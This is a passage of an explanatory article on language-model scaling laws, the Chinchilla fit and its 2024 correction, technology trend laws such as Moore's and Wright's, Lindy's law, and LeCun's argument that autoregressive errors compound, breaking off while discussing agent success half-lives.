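# Limits of autoregressive language model scaling and the use of trend extrapolation to forecast AI progress

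## Language-model scaling and technology trend laws

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and research agents all run on such programs. These models have improved steadily since the late 2010s, while their developers have used exponentially more computation to train them. Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) assume that these trends will continue. This method, called trend extrapolation, fits a curve to the past values of a quantity and extends it to predict future values. How much to trust the forecast depends on what the curve measures and what has driven the trend.

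### Writing one token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In its example, a neural network takes the words "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for every possible next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your", and very little for "of". The program picks a word at random, in proportion to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, which gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the network produces a special marker for the end of the response. A model is autoregressive if it makes each prediction from all the text so far, including its own earlier output.

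Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens match whole words. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 12-word German title by Einstein that takes 27 tokens. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the largest models have trillions.

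An algorithm sets the network's parameters during training. In pretraining, the first stage, a developer gives the network a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and has it predict each token from the tokens before it. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the network would have given the correct tokens higher probabilities. Predicting well requires knowledge. For example, a network that gives a high probability to "2" after "The square root of 4 is" has learned at least that piece of arithmetic, and a network that can complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf.

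### Loss, worked by hand

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token, and lower is better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In "So long and thanks for all the fish", the first five words are the context and the last three are the words to score. The textbook example gives probabilities of 0.44 for "all" and 0.77 for "the". It gives none for "fish", so the 0.25 used here is an assumption.

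- "all": −ln 0.44 = 0.821
- "the": −ln 0.77 = 0.261
- "fish": −ln 0.25 = 1.386

The sum is 2.468, and the average over the three words is 0.823. More than half of the total comes from "fish", the one word that was hard to guess. If a better model gave "fish" a probability of 0.5 and the other two words the same probabilities as before, the average loss would drop to 0.592.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.3. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, explains it with a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some writers call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

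In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should adopt loss as a common measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. However, two models' losses are comparable only if both models split text into the same tokens and are tested on the same text under the same conditions. Loss also does not directly measure whether an answer is true or reasoning is sound. As Sebastian Raschka points out, a model can give high probability to common patterns of text and still produce a wrong answer.

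### Three places to spend compute

Developers count computation ("compute") in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. They spend it in three places, and forecasts go wrong when they mix these up.

In pretraining, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes the adjustments to the parameters, takes about twice as many. Training therefore requires about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, training DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

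After pretraining, developers train the model in shorter rounds to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. In current practice, they then use reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and each correct answer earns a reward that adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. RL therefore requires compute to generate the attempts as well as to adjust the parameters.

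Inference means running the trained model. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model of Chinchilla's size uses about four billion times less compute than pretraining the model did. But every question requires inference again, and the compute grows with the length of the output. Models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one that writes 100,000 tokens uses at least a hundred times the compute of one that writes 1,000.

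According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it use that knowledge. The best-known scaling laws cover only pretraining, but a developer can also improve a product by spending more on RL or inference, without changing the pretraining loss.

### The scaling law of 2022

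A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the compute used. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss fell as a power law of model size over many orders of magnitude. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much training text. Developers followed this advice over the next two years, building models of 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

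Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a poor use of the money. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because natural text is partly random. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

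DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a model-size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. To test their result, the team used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Despite the small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

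Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the Kaplan team's error to two features of the earlier work. It used one fixed training schedule for all models, which made short training runs look worse than they were, and many of its models had fewer than 100 million parameters. The curve was roughly straight over the range Kaplan's team measured, but extrapolating it to far larger models led to poor choices in some of the most expensive experiments in computing.

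*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found errors in this correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues could not get DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula did not fit those points. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

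DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. Stopping early also produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. In addition, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
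|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α (model size) | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β (data) | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Exponent on compute | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The correction did not change the main advice to scale parameters and text together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why: the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute only to the extent that α and β differ, and in practice they are nearly equal. The correction did matter for forecasting, though. In the corrected fit, reducible loss shrinks faster with compute, but the irreducible loss is higher and Chinchilla was already closer to it. *Chinchilla scaling*, the research institute Epoch AI's web page on the replication, lists several works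 that had relied on the old values, including Epoch's own upper bound on the compute needed to train a model able to replace human researchers.

Both fits describe models from 2022 that were trained on a single pass through their text. Developers now often deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token ratio minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes DeepMind's full dataset well, but when it is fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

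### Moore, Wright and Kurzweil

Forecasters were extrapolating technology trends long before language models existed, and three "laws" from that tradition often come up in arguments about AI. Each describes a regular pattern of growth or decline observed in some quantity, rather than a law of nature, and each pattern has a different cause.

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip as a function of time alone, with the number doubling at a fixed interval. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) estimates that by 2022 transistor density was taking more than three years to double. Over a decade, density grows by a factor of about 1,000 if it doubles every year, 32 if it doubles every two years, and 10 if it doubles every three.

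Growth in chip speed slowed too. Until about 2005, each new generation of chips also ran at a frequency about 40% higher, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Together with better designs, this doubled performance about every two years, a thousandfold gain in two decades. When the frequency gains ended, manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip, which speeds up only work that a program can split up. Zhang proposes a replacement curve that keeps rising, but at a steadily declining percentage rate. It fits his data better than a plain exponential, though he chose it after the slowdown, which made a good fit easier to achieve. Moore anticipated the slowdown in 2003, when he said that "no exponential is forever" but that "forever" can be delayed.

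Wright's law is older than Moore's law. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. The figure usually quoted for labour is 20%. Under Wright's law, unit costs fall because manufacturers learn as they produce more, so costs don't fall while a factory stands idle, whereas Moore's law, taken literally, depends only on the passage of time.

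The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil set out his law of accelerating returns around 2000. It describes the pace of technological progress in general, and especially growth in the amount of computation a dollar buys. In his account, progress accelerates because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size follows an ordinary exponential, with a constant percentage growth rate, but Kurzweil claimed that the rate itself rises over time. He also held that when one technology, such as the vacuum tube, reaches its limits, another replaces it and the overall trend continues. This makes the law hard to refute, because a stalled technology can always be interpreted as one that is being replaced.

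### From a power law to an exponential

Wright's law and Moore's law can describe the same history. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, then cost falls by 20% every two years. The power law in production becomes an exponential in time, as in Moore's law, only because production grows exponentially.

The same thing happens with language models. For a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean less text, and the best split is the point where a small shift either way gains as much as it loses. In symbols, that is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two penalties then stay in a constant proportion as the budget grows, and both shrink at the same rate:

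reducible loss ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The exponent γ is about 0.15 with DeepMind's published values and about 0.18 with the corrected ones. Expressed as a reduction per doubling, as in Wright's law, a γ of 0.15 means that each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes roughly a hundred times the compute.

If compute grows fourfold every year, the reducible loss is multiplied by 4^(−0.15t) after t years. It falls by about 19% each year, since 4^(−0.15) ≈ 0.81. This is exponential decay with a half-life of a little over three years. With the corrected exponent, the loss falls by 22% a year.

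The decline depends on how fast compute grows, not on the passage of time. If compute only doubled each year, the reducible loss would fall by 10% a year. If developers instead added an amount of compute equal to the starting amount each year, the loss would fall by 10% in the first year, 6% in the second and just over 1% in the tenth. If they stopped adding compute, progress from this source would stop. When transistor density doubles every three years, it grows by about 26% a year, so most of a fourfold yearly increase in compute has to come from better chip designs, more chips and longer training runs, and the last two cost money.

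Even while the inputs keep growing on schedule, loss falls by less each year. Chinchilla's reducible loss under the original fit was 0.25. A 19% annual cut lowers it by 0.05 in the first year and by under 0.04 in the second, while the floor stays at 1.69. A chart of total loss would therefore flatten even if the law held perfectly. An accelerating decline needs another explanation, such as better methods or data, which the formula holds constant. OpenAI's own loss record shows such an acceleration, with loss falling about seven times faster from early 2026 than before, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

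### From loss to ability

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do mostly rely on time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than on loss. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The ECI is a single score that Epoch AI computes from a model's results on many benchmarks.

No formula as simple as DeepMind's connects loss to either of them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, as measured by perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as they did at the frontier of all such models. About half of the progress would therefore have continued without any improvement in pretraining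 loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

Predictions about the next several years therefore depend on more than one trend, and there are four competing views. Some forecasters expect inputs to keep multiplying and ability to keep rising with them, as both have so far. Critics of the design argue that next-token prediction cannot produce some abilities at any scale. Others expect more compute to keep helping, but think each gain will cost more than the last until developers can no longer pay for it. And some expect AI systems to take over much of the research that improves them, which would introduce Kurzweil's feedback and make progress faster than the current trend. These groups disagree about how much new ability the next hundredfold increase in compute and research effort will produce, and how soon that increase can happen.

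## The case for extending the trend lines

Forecasters who extend the trend lines argue that a trend that has lasted for years, through several changes of method, will probably last a few more, and that people who predict its end usually do so too soon. This argument does not require knowing why scaling works. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, made a full case for it in May 2026 in two essays on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* and *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

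In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that can make use of more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision. A year later, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen defended what he called the scaling hypothesis: simple neural networks would keep gaining abilities as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. Both writers gave reasons to expect the trend to continue, but a forecaster also needs some idea of how long it will last.

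### Calling the bend too early

A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, grows exponentially at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In an epidemic, for example, cases multiply while most people are still uninfected, then slow as the virus runs out of new hosts. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but he objects to forecasters who assume, without a reason, that the curve is flattening now.

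The logistic curve, the simplest sigmoid, shows why it is so hard to predict where an exponential trend will bend. The curve lies below its original exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so the gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 10% at 10%. If the data up to that point are noisy by 10% or more, a curve fitted to them can put the ceiling almost anywhere. Extrapolators also get very little warning, because the quantity needs only a little over three of its original doubling times to go from 10% of the ceiling to half, where its growth rate has halved.

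Alexander's examples all involve forecasters who expected a trend to bend, but it did not bend when they predicted. In countries where birth rates were falling, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. He thinks South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, years after the UN first expected it to. His leading example is a levelling-off curve that a Wharton team fitted in early 2026 to the time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR.

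Solar power is the best-documented case. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted successive editions of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual World Energy Outlook against actual global installations. Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then projected flat annual installations from there. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) covers an edition whose baseline projected that installations would fall to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035. The world installed 553 GW in 2024, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*.

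The baselines were scenarios that assumed particular government policies, so the agency can fairly say that it did not intend them as forecasts. But those assumptions don't fully explain why the baselines underestimated solar. Researchers at LUT University in Finland examined the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that even the most progressive scenarios, which assumed much stronger climate policy, vastly underestimated it, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

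The latest figures are less favourable to extrapolation. Annual solar installations grew by about a third a year from roughly 100 GW in 2018 until 2024. In 2025 they grew by only about a tenth, to just over 600 GW, according to IEA figures in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. China accounted for nearly 370 GW of that, partly because developers hurried to finish projects before the government replaced fixed tariffs with competitive pricing. In November 2026 the IEA forecast another 3,600 GW for 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year. If the IEA is right this time, annual installations have levelled off at more than six times their 2018 level.

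### A test on 62 technologies

An advocate's examples are weak evidence of how often trends continue. A better test is to check predictions against later data for many technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, using yearly records of cost and production that ran for 10 to 39 years. They fitted several formulas to the data up to a past year and compared each formula's predictions with the costs that followed.

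They tested six formulas. The first two were Wright's law with and without a one-year lag, and the third was a version of Moore's law in which cost falls exponentially with time. The fourth used only annual production, to capture economies of scale, and the last two each combined two variables. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

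The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but predicted the future so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which extra parameters let a formula match noise. A sigmoid carries a similar risk because it adds a third parameter, the ceiling, to the exponential's two, and early data barely constrain that ceiling.

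The expected error grew as the team forecast further ahead. Using data ending in 2009, they predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents). In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond later derived a general formula for such errors from data on 53 technologies.

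This is evidence for extrapolation, but it is limited. The formulas predicted unit costs, which are easier to define than the abilities of a language model. Differences in predictability between technologies were also about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so it matters much more whether AI is as predictable as the cost of beer, one of the most predictable series, than whether a forecaster uses Moore's law or Wright's. Annual production rarely fell much in any of the 62 records, so Nagy and colleagues tested what happens to a trend while its inputs keep growing. Their results don't show what would happen to AI if developers stopped increasing their spending.

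### When a method runs out

Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that leveled off. Aircraft designers improved propeller planes until those reached their limits, then moved to jets, and the record rose through three or four generations of technology before stopping at about 3,500 km/h. He says it stopped because the last engine type had reached its limits and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

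Extrapolators see the same kind of succession in language models. Developers added training on human feedback in 2022 and long written reasoning in 2024, and the models kept improving. Ivanov's finding that open-weight models improved at about half the frontier's pace, even with pretraining held equal, fits this picture. It also supports a more general argument for extrapolating the trend rather than relying on a detailed account of its causes. A forecaster who lists a trend's known drivers and their limits leaves out the drivers nobody has found yet, and so tends to predict a halt too soon.

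The airspeed record shows the weakness of that argument. New engines kept raising the record for decades and then stopped, and no one could have told from the curve which generation would be the last. Chip frequencies are a milder case, because multiple processors made up for part of the gains lost after 2005.

### Lindy's law

To predict how long a trend will last, Alexander first recommends understanding the process behind it, as an epidemiologist does with a virus. For people who don't trust anyone's model of AI progress, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that something will probably last about as long in the future as it already has.

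In the version Alexander uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least t more years, and so a probability of t/(T + t) of ending within that time. He counts the scaling era from 2019, so T is 7, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance rises to 50% within seven years and 75% within 21 years.

He describes this as the trend lasting "on average, another seven years", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of enormously long survival. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the median and the average cannot both equal the present age. If the average does, the probability of lasting t more years becomes (T/(T + t))², and the chance that scaling ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%. The starting date matters just as much:

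| Trend counted from | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years (median remaining life equals age) | Same chance (average remaining life equals age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 21% |

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Nothing in the formula says which row to use.

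The rule also assumes almost complete ignorance. The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived it in 1993 by supposing that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life, so that we are as likely to be in the first half as in the second. He also gave a version that starts by treating every order of magnitude of lifespan as equally likely. Ord derives it a third way, by supposing that a trend has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year. Each year the trend survives makes a high chance less plausible, so its expected remaining life grows even though its actual chance of ending has not changed. Ord warns that Gott's argument depends on "knowing exactly nothing", and that any further information changes the answer.

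The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that both of Gott's derivations are wrong. Half of all things are in the first half of their lives, but once we know how old a particular thing is, the odds that it is in its first half also depend on what we believed about lifespans beforehand. Gott's rule follows only if those beliefs include no typical timescale and the probability of a total lifespan falls as one over its square.

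In 1999 Caves challenged Gott to bet on his rule. He listed 24 pets belonging to people in his department and picked the six dogs that were more than ten years old. For each dog, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined to bet, and all six dogs had died by mid-2008.

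AI scaling has timescales too, though they are less well known than the lifespan of a dog. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, and companies can only multiply their budgets so many times. Alexander knows this, and offers Lindy's law as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. It is a reply to anyone who is certain that scaling is about to stop but has no particular reason for thinking so. It is a poor substitute for checking the inputs, and the 22% figure should not carry much weight once someone has checked them.

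### If language models are not enough

Some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think that language models will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Alexander replies in his second essay that a new paradigm might not take long. LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models, so the field would need an advance on the scale of the transformer, which is nine years old. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. That might require an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to sixteen years ago.

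Lindy's law gives median waits of nine and sixteen years. Under the law, the chance that the advance comes within t years is t/(T + t), where T is the median wait. That chance reaches 25% at t = T/3, which is three years in the first case and about five in the second. Alexander notes that many people who think language models are sufficient for AGI expect it at roughly that time anyway.

The same formula also gives a one-in-four chance, which he does not mention, that the wait exceeds three times the present age, or 27 years for an advance like the transformer and 48 for one like deep learning. His own list of landmarks contains a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The calculation is a good reply to someone who says that the need for a new paradigm puts AGI safely far away. It does not establish that the delay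 would be small, since a median wait of sixteen years is long by the standards of this debate.

Alexander gives several reasons to expect a shorter wait than Lindy's law implies. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets any increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas, and AI systems are beginning to add to the workforce. A new method would also need less time to mature. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, whereas the next method would start with the data centres already built. Finally, he says that companies have little reason to look hard for a replacement while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would try the alternatives they already have, and he expects only "a few months of confusion".

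The point about data centres is the strongest of these, provided the new method runs well on the same chips and improves with more computation. The estimate of a few months is a guess. One objection from Astral Codex Ten's readers concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. Some, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, think a system trained mainly by imitation cannot acquire this ability later, so developers would have to build it in from the start. Others suspect the obstacle is mostly cost, since companies already replace their models every few months. If the first group is right, the data centres would still be useful, but much of the work on existing models might not be.

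### Which trends people notice

Gott's argument assumes that we look at a trend at a random moment. But people start asking how long a boom will last after it has already run for some years, often when it is growing fastest. A forecaster who hears about every fad near its peak will overestimate how long fads last. The tests on past technologies have a related problem. Nagy and colleagues only included technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data, which left out products abandoned after four years.

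Extrapolators can answer part of this objection. A trend's survival is some evidence that it will continue, because weak trends tend to end early, and Ord shows that this sorting alone can produce Lindy's law in a mixed population. A technology that has grown rapidly for seven years also resembles those in the database more than those that failed immediately. Still, the database cannot show how many trends looked strong in their seventh year but ended by their tenth.

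Other exponentials stopped for reasons that people already understood. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The annual growth rate peaked later that decade and has since fallen by more than half. Demographers had already described the mechanism, in which families have fewer children as countries become richer and fewer children die.

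This weakens Alexander's argument less than it seems to, because he asks sceptics for exactly this kind of mechanism. But it does show that anyone can make extrapolation look good or bad by choosing the right examples. Demography alone supplies both kinds, since forecasters went wrong on population growth by extending the trend, and the UN went wrong on fertility by assuming the trend would change. A large database of cases leaves less room for selection, but someone still has to decide that language models belong in the same category as transistors and solar panels.

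### Kurzweil and inevitability

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns accommodates the flattening of the airspeed record, because it predicts that a steeper S-curve will take over from each one that flattens. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) argue that the law is more a philosophy of history than a finding about technology. Kurzweil traces the pattern back to the first chemical structures that formed after the Big Bang, and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, which he calls our "destiny".

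The historian Henry Adams made an early attempt to forecast progress by extending a trend. In 1904 he noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini also criticize the other side. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent opponent, believes that competitive growth naturally follows S-curves, and says he has probably fitted more of them than anyone else. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. His ceiling was too low even though a percentage has a known maximum, which makes it the easiest case for this method.

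Fisher and Severini's criticism works best against Kurzweil's certainty and his timescale. Alexander's argument requires neither, since it is compatible with a 22% chance that the trend breaks within two years and does not depend on any law of history. But Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the trend will stop before AI reaches some dangerous level, while Fisher and Severini put it on anyone who says that AI will transform society. The record of solar power and the 62 technologies favours Alexander when the forecast is that a measured trend will continue for two more years. A claim about what AI will do to society needs more support, including evidence that the measured quantity corresponds to the ability in question.

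Fisher and Severini also argue that belief that AGI is inevitable puts pressure on companies and governments to get there first, which helps to bring it about. This applies to short forecasts because it is partly a cause of the spending that drives the trend. The belief can keep a curve rising for longer than its critics expect, but the curve could also bend because investors change their minds, even if no technical limit is near.

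## The case that next-token prediction has limits scaling cannot remove

Other critics do expect a technical limit, because each prediction a language model makes builds on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. This is the basis of the best-known argument that language models cannot reach general intelligence, made by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta. If he is right, larger models will get better at short answers but keep failing at long ones.

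### LeCun's formula

Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing the model writes later can bring it back. The first token is right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of n tokens with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time.

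LeCun put the formula on a slide at a New York University seminar, with the note "assuming independence of errors" and the conclusion that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to the news site PPC Land. He accepted that training makes e smaller, but added that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely", in posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*.

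In 2026 LeCun emphasized a different objection, about what a model can learn from text and images, which could be correct even if the formula is wrong. In Paris in July, he said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul in October, he granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that it lacks a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world and that robots still struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do without training. As an alternative, his company AMI Labs is building "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change in response to an action and use those predictions to plan (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*).

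In a third objection, Gary Marcus argues that recent methods have helped mathematics more than other fields because a computer can verify a proof. He says AI is still too untrustworthy for many uses that lack a similar check.

### Whether errors are independent and permanent

LeCun's formula is algebraically correct, so any dispute has to be about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

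The share of fully correct answers depends heavily on whether token errors are independent. An error rate of 1% means an average of ten bad tokens in a 1,000-token answer. If the errors are independent, almost every answer contains at least one. But if a tenth of the answers contain a hundred bad tokens each and the rest contain none, 90% of the answers are entirely correct. Errors cluster in roughly this way when a model has either learned how to do a problem or hasn't.

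Dependence can also raise the error rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn, they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can keep carrying out simple steps. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reasoned in writing before each answer.

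The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model, in which an answer is either on track or off track and can return to the track at any step. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer goes off track with probability 1% per token and returns with probability 10%. Its chance of being on track then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer gets. Miranda proposes this as an experiment and gives no results, but other evidence suggests that language models can recover from errors. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one often repeated the action that had failed.

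If a model could not recover from errors, it would need an error rate of about one in 144,000 tokens to be right half the time on a hard problem that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. More plausibly, models make many more mistakes than that and correct some of them.

But a model has to notice a mistake to recover from it. A programming agent can run its code and see it fail, while a model writing legal advice gets no such signal, so LeCun's formula may be more accurate there.

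### The same formula as a growth law

Even with all three assumptions in place, the formula gives critics less than it seems to. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1%, 693 at 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the achievable length about ten times as great. If each year's models cut the error rate by a constant percentage, the length grows exponentially, so the argument that was meant to show why scaling fails also describes how it could succeed.

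The "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper is that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% on a test of single steps looks like the end of a flattening curve, although it allows tasks ten times as long. In their experiment, models with near-perfect accuracy on one step differed widely in how many steps they could complete in a row. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

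The formula is much less encouraging for work that must be reliable, because tasks an agent completes 99% of the time can be only 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work on Lindy's law is discussed above, applied this reasoning to real agents.

### The half-life of an agent

METR measured how often AI agents completed 170 tasks, most of them in software, and how long each task took a skilled human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a model with one parameter per agent fit the results about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour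 tasks.

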